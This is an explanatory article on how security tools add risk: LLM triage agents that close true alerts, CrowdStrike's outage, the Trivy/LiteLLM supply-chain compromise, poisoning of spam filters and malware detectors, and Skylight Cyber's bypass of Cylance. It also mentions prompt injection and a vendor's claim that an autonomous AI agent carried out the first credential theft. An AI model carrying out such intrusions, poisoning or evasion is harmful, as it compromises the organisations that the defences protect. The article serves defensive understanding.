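# How AI security tools create new vulnerabilities, and why people ignore or over-trust their warnings

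## When a defence adds a vulnerability

Security tools are programs that monitor an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for signs of attack and warn someone when they find any. Some also intervene automatically. Examples include virus scanners, spam filters and intrusion detection systems. Many use machine learning, and a growing number use language models.

An AI security tool can leave its owner worse off in two ways. Attackers can break into the tool or turn it against the organisation that installed it, and the people who receive its warnings can ignore a true one or trust a false one. News reports often fail to distinguish these problems from each other, or from cases where the tool simply misses a threat.

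### From event to response

*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the work into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter, and responding. Suppose an employee opens an email attachment and a hidden program starts encrypting files. Software on the laptop sends a record of each step, called an event, to a central store. A detector, a program that sorts events, files or messages into harmful and harmless, checks these events. If it finds something that looks harmful, it sends a message, called an alert, to a person or another program. In triage, someone takes a first look at the alert and either closes it or passes it on. If it is passed on, a colleague works out what happened, and somebody disconnects the laptop from the network.

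In a large organisation the people doing this form a security operations centre, or SOC. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which junior analysts do triage, a second tier investigates, and a third hunts for intruders that no alert has revealed. The paper cites practitioner reports of large companies whose central stores take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. People see only the events that the detectors pick out.

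Endpoint detection and response (EDR) matters especially here because it covers several stages at once. It is security software that runs on each computer, watches behaviour, and can block a program or delete a file. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), in which the White House budget office told US federal agencies to adopt EDR, defines it as continuous real-time monitoring of laptops, phones and servers combined with automated, rule-based response and analysis. EDR is now the main source of work for many SOCs. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which reports a survey of security staff by the training organisation SANS, found that alerts from endpoint software trigger a response at 86% of respondents' centres, more than any other source.

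Machine learning entered this chain at the detection stage. Older virus scanners compare a file with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. A learned detector instead learns which features tend to go with each label from a large collection of files labelled harmful or harmless. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a public collection for this purpose. It covers more than 3.2 million files and represents each Windows program as a list of 2,568 numbers describing its size, text strings, digital signature and other features. Commercial scanners generally combine signatures with learned models.

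Language models have since moved into the later stages, mostly as agents, which are models that can use tools over many steps, for example to query logs. Microsoft sells one that starts when a relevant alert appears, gathers evidence and decides whether the alert is real. It closes the alerts it judges false and leaves the rest open for an analyst. The agent is generally available for emails that staff report as suspicious and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. Another Microsoft agent works earlier in the chain and raises new alerts. Microsoft puts this agent's precision, the share of its alerts that are true, at above 85%, so as many as one in seven could be wrong.

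Products differ in how much they leave to people. Elastic's AlertZero, reported in November as a technical preview, investigates alerts and proposes responses (Daws, 2026, *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams*). An agent from Blackpoint Cyber goes further and contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). It is less clear how routine the use of such tools has become. Of the 444 people who answered Crowley's survey, 79% used some AI or machine learning tool at work, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow.

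### Hits, misses and the threshold

When a file is harmful, a detector can raise an alert (a hit) or stay silent (a miss). When a file is harmless, it can raise an alert (a false alarm) or correctly stay silent. Most learned detectors produce a score, and the owner or vendor picks the threshold above which the tool raises an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The figures below are invented and describe a scanner that has scored 100 harmful and 900 harmless files from 0 to 100.

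| Alert when the score is above | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 70 | 30 | 3 |
| 70 | 88 | 12 | 20 |
| 50 | 96 | 4 | 80 |
| 30 | 99 | 1 | 250 |

Every row contains errors because some harmless installers and some malware look alike, so their scores overlap. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a detection rate alone. NIST (2003), the US standards institute, warned testers to measure detections and false alarms with the same settings, since anyone can tune a detector to look good on one of the two.

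Ndichu and colleagues point out that when software filters alerts, letting a false alarm through wastes an analyst's time, while suppressing a true alert can do damage with no upper limit. They report that production systems typically aim to suppress less than 2% of true alerts, which is a reason to set the threshold low. But real attacks are far rarer than the one in ten in the table, so at a low threshold false alarms can far outnumber true alerts.

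Getting a better detector is easily confused with moving the threshold of the old one. A triage agent is a detector because it sorts alerts into harmful and harmless, and closing a true alert is a miss. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded company activity and had language-model agents triage 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. Agents organised in five common ways missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. A new design, in which one agent argues against the proposed verdict and a separate one judges, missed 3.1%, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others.

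Nearly all the extra work came from real attacks that the other agents had been closing, so this is mostly not the trade in the table. A flawless triage would have escalated 225 of the 1,247 alerts, or 18.0%. The result still deserves some caution because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. An analyst who knew that could have sorted almost the whole set by rule name.

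Results also depend on how much of the investigation the agent must do itself. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5, was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms in two small sets totalling 135 alerts, and remained highly accurate on real ones. But that benchmark includes a relevant recording of network traffic with each alert. Tsegai and colleagues made their agents decide what to look for, which is closer to the real job.

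### Would the harm have been possible without the tool?

An organisation's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can feed input to its systems or otherwise influence them. NIST's glossary also includes the points from which an attacker could extract data. Privilege is what a system allows a program to do, such as reading every file, stopping other programs or locking an account.

Security tools usually have to read what strangers send, because attacks arrive that way, and they need enough privilege to inspect and stop other programs. They also need to cover as many of an organisation's machines as possible. Young's memo told agencies to gather data from as many endpoints as they could, which makes sense for detection but also means that a flaw in one product can reach almost every machine an agency has.

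When an organisation suffers harm with a security tool in place, the question is whether that harm would have been possible without the tool. Three invented cases illustrate this.

Suppose a scanner passes an emailed virus as clean and an employee opens it. The scanner failed to help, but it didn't help the attacker either, because the employee would have opened the virus without it. Such misses are fairly common. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first. The collection leaves out the worst cases, because the researchers counted a file as malicious only if at least five products later flagged it.

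In the next case, an attacker emails a malicious file to someone who is on holiday, and nobody would ever have opened it. The scanner opens it automatically, and a bug in the scanner's file-reading code lets the attacker take control of the scanner, with all its privileges. Without the scanner, the file would have remained unopened and harmless, so the tool has enlarged the attack surface.

Finally, a scanner may correctly flag a virus, but the alert joins a queue of four thousand others and nobody reads it before the damage is done. The virus would have done the same damage without the scanner, so the test gives the same result as for the overlooked virus. The two cases need different remedies, so we also have to ask whether the tool raised a true alert. If it did, a more sensitive scanner will not help and might make the queue longer.

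This sorting is fairly close to the one in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which draws on more than 200 incident reports. Hoffmann counts something as AI harm only if what the system did is directly linked to the harm that followed. Her categories include attacks on AI systems (the hijacked scanner, if it uses AI), AI failures (the overlooked virus) and failures of human oversight (close to the unread alert, though her examples are mostly of people who accepted a wrong output). The counterfactual question is stricter. A learned scanner that passes a virus as clean has made an error that contributed to harm, but it has not made possible anything that was impossible before.

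A security tool that adds a vulnerability may still be well worth keeping. For example, a scanner might stop a thousand viruses but let in one attacker through a bug of its own.

### Where the test becomes hard

Whether a harm would have been possible without the tool is harder to answer when the tool changes what people do. A company that blocks all attachments from unknown senders might buy a scanner, trust it, and lift the block. If the scanner then misses a virus from an unknown sender, the answer depends on what "without the tool" means. The virus could easily have got through if the company had simply switched the scanner off, because the block was already gone. But if the company had never bought the scanner, the block would still have been in place and would have stopped the email.

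The second reading seems right, since the purchase led to lifting the block. But no attacker exploited a flaw in the scanner. The new vulnerability came from a decision about how far to trust the scanner, and fixing the scanner's code would not remove it. Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for something similar, where a system works as intended and the damage comes from how it fits into its surroundings.

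It is hard to say how often this happens. Crowley argues that leaders with an incomplete view of their own networks overestimate their coverage and end up with "false confidence at the board level". In the same survey report, Maxim Deweerdt, an instructor with 15 years in incident response, says that most teams he works with have engineered their coverage of computers but only assumed that user accounts are covered too. Both are experienced observers, but they are giving interpretations. The survey included no question about whether anyone had dropped a precaution after buying a tool.

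Triage agents raise the same difficulty more sharply. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review, so if an agent closes a true alert, the attack goes on. Whether the agent made things worse depends on what would have happened to the alert otherwise. In a quiet SOC, an analyst would probably have read it, so the agent's error adds a danger. If the SOC had a backlog of weeks, probably nobody would have read it, and the error changes nothing. For such cases, it is more useful to ask whether the tool made the harm more likely than whether it made the harm possible.

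### Avoidable faults and built-in weaknesses

When a security tool adds a vulnerability, it matters whether a competent designer could have avoided it. The bug in the hijacked scanner is avoidable. Programmers know how to write file-reading code that resists such attacks, and how to run it in a sandbox with almost no privileges so that a hijacker gains little. The vendor can also issue a fix that removes the bug.

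Other weaknesses are inherent in the technique. As long as harmful and harmless files get overlapping scores, every threshold produces errors, however careful the engineer. Anyone who can corrupt a detector's training data can influence the detector, and attackers can evade a detector that relies on patterns by changing the pattern. In *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) give the example of spam filters. Spammers reword their messages until they get past the filter, the filter's makers retrain it, and the spammers start again. Hoffmann argues more generally that finding and patching holes works poorly for machine learning. An effective patch may not exist or may reduce performance too much, and a defence against one attack often fails against similar attacks.

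Language models add a new weakness, prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an outsider as an instruction. Schröer and colleagues observe that a conventional learned spam detector is immune to this because it does not take instructions. Anyone replacing an older tool may therefore find it useful to ask whether a given harm would have been possible with the old detector still in place.

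The line between built-in weaknesses and avoidable faults can move, because a designer's choices can turn the first into the second. Schröer and colleagues insist on separating an AI model from the system around it, which is a useful distinction here. It may be impossible to build a language model that no email will ever mislead, but designers choose whether the model that reads the emails can also lock accounts. Hoffmann advises assuming that attackers will compromise parts of the system and letting no important action depend on a single input.

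In line with some of this reasoning, Microsoft's documentation for its triage agent recommends giving the agent only the permissions it requires. For cloud alerts, these are two kinds of read access and the right to manage alerts. These permissions would not let an attacker who misled the agent delete a file or lock out a user. But the right to manage alerts includes the right to close them, which the agent needs to do its job.

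## Security software with too much access: bugs, faulty updates and poisoned releases

A bug in a virus scanner is much more dangerous than the same bug in a photo viewer, because the scanner opens untrusted files automatically, with high privileges, on nearly every machine an organisation has.

Security software also updates itself so that it can detect new attacks. A faulty update from the vendor, or a malicious one that an attacker publishes under the vendor's name, can therefore reach a large share of customers within hours.

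Each of these properties increases the damage the others can do. One technician can repair ten crashed computers in a morning, but in July 2024 a fault of this kind crashed more than eight million.

### Bugs in the code that reads files and traffic

On 19 March 2004 a worm called Witty began to spread across the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Witty infected computers through products that inspected network traffic for attacks, made by the US security vendor Internet Security Systems (ISS).

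The flaw was in the code that analysed messages from a chat program. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) explains that the products copied each message into a fixed-size area of memory. A message that was too long spilled into neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one could make the product run the worm's instructions instead of its own.

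The worm could infect computers that did not have the chat program, because the ISS products analysed any message that looked like chat traffic, even if no program on the computer was set to receive it. Some products were infected by traffic addressed to other computers, because they were designed to monitor everything sent over the network.

CAIDA (2004), a research group that monitors a large block of unused internet addresses, counted about 12,000 computers infected by the Witty worm. The worm reached most of the vulnerable machines within 45 minutes and overwrote random parts of their disks until the machines stopped working. The true number of infections may be higher, because many machines probably stopped working before CAIDA could detect them and firewalls hid others, as Mikko (2004) pointed out in *Witty once more*.

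Even so, Witty was small for its time. An earlier worm, SQL Slammer, infected at least 75,000 computers. Witty was unusual because it could infect only computers running ISS security software, so the harm would have been impossible without the tool.

The attacker may also have known where to find the product. Kumar and colleagues traced 135 of the infected machines to a single US military site, and 110 of them showed signs of infection within ten seconds of the start of the attack. Random searching could not have found them that fast, so the researchers concluded that the attacker probably had a list of targets.

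ISS had published a fix only the day before. CAIDA concluded that security cannot depend on users to watch for announcements and install patches themselves. This is a strong argument for software that updates itself.

Twelve years later Ormandy (2016), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, reported similar flaws in the engine behind all of Symantec's and Norton's antivirus products. One involved packed programs, which have been compressed to make them smaller. Compression changes what a program looks like, so a scanner has to unpack it before checking it. Symantec's engine set aside memory according to one size stated in the file, then copied in data according to another. If the two sizes disagreed, the data could overflow that memory, much as in the ISS products.

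On Windows, Symantec ran this unpacking code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code has complete control of the machine. The engine also inspected every file as it arrived. An attacker could therefore take over a computer by emailing its owner a file, even if the owner never opened the file or read the email.

Another of the flaws was in the code for reading PowerPoint files, and it could be triggered only when the engine applied its most aggressive checks. Aggressive checking was not the default setting, but Ormandy found that the default setting switched to it automatically when a file had certain odd features, so a suspicious-looking file could still reach the vulnerable code.

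These faults were avoidable. Ormandy recommended running such code in a sandbox, and found that Symantec had not updated some of the open-source code in its engine for at least seven years, although dozens of flaws in that code were public. Project Zero had also found comparable problems at Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky, FireEye and others. Ormandy did not describe any criminal use of the flaws he reported, so Witty remains the better evidence that attackers will exploit this kind of bug.

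### A faulty update without an attacker

CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, includes a sensor that runs on each customer's computer. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel and starts early in the boot process, so that it can catch malware that also starts early. New versions of the sensor go through long testing. To keep up with attackers between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules, which the sensor reads as data. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

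CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the problem to a miscount in February 2024, when the company added a new type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels between Windows programs. The definition of this type listed 21 pieces of information that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

For months this did no harm, because the early rules accepted any value in the 21st field and the sensor never read it. But one of the two rules released on 19 July required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory outside the list, and crashed. Because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed too. Restarting didn't help, because the sensor started again with every boot.

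Several ordinary checks could have caught this:

- When CrowdStrike built the sensor, no check compared the number of fields in the definition with the number that the code supplied.
- The sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it.
- The program that vetted new rule files assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- The 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the 21st field.
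- CrowdStrike tested the new rule type with a sample rule, but did not run each later rule through the sensor before release.

The company also did not stage the release of these files, which would have meant updating a small group of computers first and the others only if nothing broke. This was probably the most important omission, because a staged release would have limited the damage from almost any mistake that crashes computers. Each check on the list works only for a kind of mistake that an engineer anticipated.

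By 29 July about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online. CrowdStrike corrected the count and began adding the missing checks within days. It also began releasing rule files in stages and let customers choose when and where to receive them. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company and an outside reviewer both found that an attacker could not have exploited the bug. The outage therefore shows that security software's privileged access and wide reach can cause harm without an attacker.

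Microsoft's part has taken longer because it involves changing what Windows lets security products do outside the kernel. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that significant work remained before a robust security product could stop relying on a kernel driver for at least some of its functions. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview of Windows features that let security vendors run their products outside the kernel. It also said vendors in its antivirus programme would have to release their updates gradually.

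### The Trivy compromise

A poisoned release is a malicious version of a program that reaches users through the maker's own channels. This is unrelated to poisoning a detector's training data. The largest recent case began with Trivy, a free, non-AI scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws.

Many companies run Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish their software. A pipeline needs credentials, such as keys for publishing the finished program or changing settings at a cloud provider. In a badly configured pipeline, any program that runs can read all of them. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP used malicious versions of Trivy to collect these credentials, then used some of them to publish malicious versions of other tools.

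The sequence below combines accounts published by three of the victims. Aqua Security published *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), and Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in source code, published an incident summary (2026). The third account, *Security Townhall Updates*, is by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the chief executive and technology chief of LiteLLM, a popular gateway to language models.

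| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late February | Attackers exploit a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation and steal a powerful access token |
| 1 March | Aqua discloses the theft and replaces credentials, but some of the old ones keep working |
| 19 March | Attackers publish malicious Trivy releases; stolen credentials give them access to Checkmarx's code |
| 22 March | Attackers get back into Aqua's systems and publish more malicious releases |
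| 23 March | Attackers publish malicious versions of Checkmarx's tools |
| 24 March | Attackers publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM |
| 22 April | Attackers publish a second set of malicious Checkmarx releases |
| 9 May | Attackers publish a malicious Checkmarx plugin |

Most of the affected pipelines ran the malicious code without anyone choosing to install a new version of Trivy. A pipeline often refers to a tool by a version label, and whoever controls the tool's project can point an old label at new code. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Their code stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

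Aqua might have prevented the March attack if it had replaced its credentials properly after the February theft. According to the advisory text published by GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, Aqua did not cancel all the old credentials at the same time. The replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

Checkmarx then had a similar problem. It began replacing exposed credentials in March, but the attackers published again in April using credentials that had remained in a cache. Checkmarx believes that the malicious plugin in May also came from access gained in March. Both companies specialise in security, which suggests that finding and cancelling every stolen credential is hard even for people who know how important it is.

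Who carried out the first theft is less certain. ARMO (2026), another security vendor, attributes it to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw, while Aqua's timeline mentions only "attackers". The later steps do not depend on who it was.

LiteLLM was compromised because it scanned its own software with Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff name three causes: the pipeline did not pin Trivy to one exact copy, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and the publishing credentials were permanently available there. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although its only job was to look for flaws.

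The company says the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes. Hartman and Johnson's *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* (2026) gives a figure of about three hours, and Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* (2026) gives about five. The figures seem to differ partly because they define availability differently, since the package index quarantined the files after 40 minutes but did not delete them until more than five hours after their release. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) treats anyone who installed or upgraded the package during the whole period as possibly affected. Users of the company's official container image were safe because it pins its packages.

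The European Commission was another victim. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that the attackers got in through a version of Trivy that the Commission had received as a normal software update. They obtained a cloud key on 19 March and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data came from websites that the Commission hosted for up to 71 clients.

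Estimates of the total damage vary widely. Hartman and Johnson cite an estimate by the security company Mandiant that more than 1,000 cloud software environments were affected in the first week. The security company CloudSEK later gave a figure of 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that this is reconstructed exposure and needs independent verification. An exposed organisation ran or may have run the malicious code, but did not necessarily lose anything.

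The consequences continue. NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites an FBI warning in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original thefts. Krebs's *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) reports that in August the Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they believe to be members of TeamPCP. According to Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026), attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM again in October, this time using stolen GitHub tokens.

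### Were the most careful organisations hit hardest?

Hartman and Johnson write that the most diligent organisations, those that scanned every build, "had the greatest exposure". They give no measurements, but arithmetic supports their claim. The malicious GitHub component was available for about 12 hours. A company that built and scanned its software every hour would have run the malicious code about 12 times, while one that scanned once a week, at a random time, would have had about a 7% chance of running it.

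However, being careful involves more than scanning often. A company that had pinned the component to a safe copy was not affected by the redirected labels, however often it scanned. A company that kept its publishing keys away from the scanner had much less to lose. So the claim holds for organisations that scanned often but took few precautions with the scanner itself. There may well be many of these, since LiteLLM's developers were among them and people install tools like Trivy in order to be careful.

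### What carries over to AI tools

Falcon uses AI, but the file that caused the outage did not. CrowdStrike describes the rules as "separate and distinct" from its AI models, which it shipped inside full sensor versions, so the models went through the slower, better-tested release channel.

The lessons about access also apply to AI security tools. An agent that triages alerts has to read material from outsiders, and it needs credentials for the mailboxes or logs it searches and for any accounts it can lock. An attacker who publishes a malicious version of the agent gets access to whatever the agent can reach, however good the original agent's judgement was.

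AI tools also tend to add a new set of keys that attackers can steal. LiteLLM, for example, is a gateway that passes requests to more than 100 language model providers, and a typical installation stores a key for each provider the organisation uses. Hartman and Johnson count LiteLLM as a security tool, although it is not one. Other AI software often includes it as a component, and the company behind it warned that people could have received a malicious version through an agent framework without having asked for LiteLLM. A business that buys an AI triage tool may therefore depend on such a gateway without knowing it.

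Faulty updates may be harder to catch in AI tools than they were in Falcon. A program can easily check that a rule requires no more than 20 values, but finding out whether a new version of a model has become worse at recognising one kind of attack takes tests with examples of that attack. A staged release might not help much, because a model that misses attacks doesn't crash anything.

### Do these tools stop more attacks than they enable?

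Most security products probably stop far more attacks than they make possible. Even in the Trivy case, alerts at the Commission's own security operations centre revealed the theft, though five days after the attackers got the key. CERT-EU still advises organisations to scan for vulnerabilities regularly.

To settle the question for a given product, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without it and count serious incidents from every cause. Ideally, a large company would choose at random which of its offices got the product first. The number of attacks that a vendor reports as blocked is a poor substitute, since nobody would have opened many of the blocked files anyway. The comparison would also have to run for many years, because the worst failures are rare. A study of Falcon that ended in June 2024 would have missed the outage in July.

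The incident reports give a fair idea of how bad a failure can be, from 12,000 ruined computers to more than 8 million crashed ones. But they don't count the attacks that the same products had stopped, so they can't show whether the products prevented more harm than they caused. Ormandy called antivirus software "a significant tradeoff" in attack surface, and his findings detail the added risk without measuring the benefit.

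The reply defends having a scanner, which critics rarely dispute. Most of the damage came from access or reach that the products didn't need. Symantec could have found the same viruses by unpacking files outside the kernel. Trivy would have found the same flaws in LiteLLM without being able to read the publishing keys.

How quickly to install updates is a harder problem, because updating fast brings in both fixes and malicious releases sooner. The Witty worm hit ISS customers who had not installed a fix within a day. In 2026, however, waiting even two days would have protected a company from the first malicious Trivy releases. Aqua's commercial product takes in new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review, and it never received the malicious version. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software.

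## Detectors that learn: poisoned training data, leaked scores and built-in exceptions

The flaws that let in the Witty worm and crashed Falcon could occur in any program with too much access. When a detector learns, attackers can also corrupt the examples it learns from, or use its scores to work out what it treats as harmless. Corrections that a vendor adds later can show attackers where the detector is weak.

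The best-documented cases date from 2008 to 2020, but the weaknesses remain. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks, still lists poisoning, evasion (changing an input so that the model misjudges it) and copying a model through its outputs. It also reports that such attacks have worked under real-world conditions and are becoming more sophisticated.

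### From features to a score

A learned detector scores a file by combining its features, using weights learned from labelled examples. The Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber took apart one such detector, the neural network in the antivirus product CylancePROTECT. According to the firm's report, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the product described each Windows program with 7,000 numbers. It multiplied these by a table of learned weights to get 256 new numbers, used a second table to get another 256, and used a third to get a single score. Scores ran from -1,000 for the most clearly malicious files to +1,000 for the most clearly harmless.

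No engineer at Cylance chose those weights individually, so nobody could check them by reading them, as a programmer might check a list of rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and legal experts, explains that weaknesses in a learned model come from a complex interaction between the data and the training method. Developers often can't predict these weaknesses before training the model, and can't test every possible input afterwards.

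### Poisoning a spam filter

Detectors need new training examples because attackers keep changing their methods. Many of these examples come from the attackers themselves. A spam filter, for example, has to learn from the messages spammers send.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested how an attacker could corrupt the training of SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on all the email it receives. The attacker could write anything in the body of an email but could not control the headers, the technical lines at the top. The filter always learned the attacker's emails as spam.

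The emails are correctly labeled as spam, but the attacker fills them with ordinary words so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate email) and 1 (typical of spam):

score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate email containing it)

Suppose an engineering company trains the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. The word "agenda" appears in 10% of the legitimate emails and 1% of the spam, so its score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain a whole dictionary. The word counts below are invented, but one of the experiments used 101 attack emails.

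| Word | Legitimate emails with the word | Spam with the word, before | Score before | Spam with the word, after | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agenda | 500 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 0.09 | 151 of 5,101 | 0.23 |
| turbine | 10 of 5,000 | 0 of 5,000 | 0.00 | 101 of 5,101 | 0.91 |

The rare word changes much more, because 101 attack emails easily outnumber the ten legitimate ones that contain it. This matters because SpamBayes judges an email only by its most telling words, at most 150 of them. Before the attack, "turbine" was excellent evidence that an email was legitimate, and now it is strong evidence of spam. (SpamBayes also moves the scores of rarely seen words slightly towards a default value, which the example leaves out.)

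Nelson and colleagues used a public collection of 92,189 emails, mostly from the archive of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on others. The most effective practical attack used 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, including slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate emails. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from such a filter.

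The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other training emails combined. A limit on message length would probably have stopped this version of the attack, although the researchers thought an attacker could adapt to such checks.

They also tried a less noticeable attack, meant to block one particular email. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer could send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the competitor's name and products. With 300 attack emails added to 5,000 training messages, guessing 30% of the words in the target email was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets. That percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

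Poisoning of this kind passes the test for a vulnerability that the tool itself adds. Without the filter, the bid would have arrived.

### Defences against poisoning, and a newer attack

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter with and without each new email, and discards the email if it makes the results clearly worse. It caught all the dictionary-style attack emails and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it could not detect the attack that targets a single email, because the damage appears only when that email arrives.

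The other defence recalculated the filter's thresholds after each round of training. The filter then stopped labelling legitimate email as spam. But even when attack emails were only 1% of the total, it labelled almost all spam "unsure", so a user would still have had to sort the spam by hand.

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) still lists RONI among the standard defences, along with searching for unusual examples and using a small set of trusted data to guide training. RONI's weakness against targeted attacks has become more important, because a recent attack on malware detectors is also targeted.

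*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the way these detectors get their labels. Nobody can examine millions of files by hand, so developers often rely on the verdicts of existing antivirus products, usually collected through a service such as VirusTotal. The EMBER2024 researchers also relied on antivirus verdicts. But a verdict can depend on a few bytes that hardly affect the features a learned detector uses. An attacker can therefore change those bytes in a piece of malware until the antivirus products label it harmless, while its features stay almost the same. A detector trained on this file then learns that files like the original malware are harmless.

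An attacker can also cause false alarms by adding suspicious bytes to a harmless program. The altered copy gets labeled malicious, and the detector learns from it to flag the real program.

On average, the poisoned detectors misclassified 92.08% of the chosen targets, although the poison for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. In a collection as large as EMBER2024, that would be about 1,900 files per target. The attack's success against a commercial product would depend on how carefully the vendor checks its data, which outsiders rarely know. A vendor that takes labels from several independent sources, such as its own analysts, should be harder to poison.

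### Copying a filter through its scores

One of Proofpoint's email filters wrote details of its spam scoring into the headers of each email, so that the organisations using it could see how the email had been rated. This becomes a problem when an outsider can also read the headers.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how that could happen. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, a customer's mail server might return the message with the filter's headers attached. The sender then had both the email and its score. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry for this flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, attackers with enough of these scores could train a copy of the filter and learn how to write emails that the filter would rate favourably.

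An attacker can test thousands of drafts on a copy of the detector without sending anything to the victim. A score also shows whether a small change in wording helped, while knowing only whether an email got through reveals little about the effect of that change.

Proofpoint accepted that every version of the product was affected but rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It made several arguments:

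- The copied score came from a spam engine that does not look for viruses or other malware.
- It was an intermediate score, which the product did not use directly to block spam.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring continuously for each recipient.

A vendor has an interest in rating its own flaw as minor, but the last two arguments are fairly strong, because a copy of a filter that keeps changing soon goes out of date. The point about the intermediate score is weaker, because such a score can still guide an attacker if it usually rises and falls with the final one.

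Proofpoint recommended setting the filter to reject mail for addresses that don't exist, which stops the messages from bouncing. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. Proofpoint said this would not make the filter less effective, but customers would lose a convenient way to see why it had stopped an email.

### How a list of exceptions helped to defeat Cylance

Cylance had installed its model on every customer's computer, so the researchers at Skylight Cyber did not need to build a copy. They worked out how to run the scoring code separately and could then score as many files as they liked.

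It also found a second mechanism, which ran after the main model and compared each file with a few dozen groups of known programs. If the file was similar enough to one of the groups, a fixed verdict replaced the model's own. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had added this mechanism to correct false alarms and misses quickly, without improving the main model.

The researchers first thought of disguising malware as a program on the list, but gave up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. However, one entry carried the name of a popular online game. This suggested that the main model had once raised false alarms about the game, and that Cylance might since have retrained it to treat the game as harmless. If so, the model might have learned to treat text from the game as a sign of safety.

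The researchers added text from the game to a well-known hacking tool, and its score rose from -852 to 999. So a bias in the main model let the malware through, not the list itself, though the list helped the researchers find that bias. The explanation about retraining is still a guess, but it is probably close to the truth because it led directly to a successful attack.

The same trick worked on all ten of the most common types of malware in May 2019. In a larger test with 384 malicious files, the model rated 88.54% as harmless after the same simple change. Skylight Cyber noted that it had always been able to get malware past antivirus products, but that this normally took time and expertise for each program.

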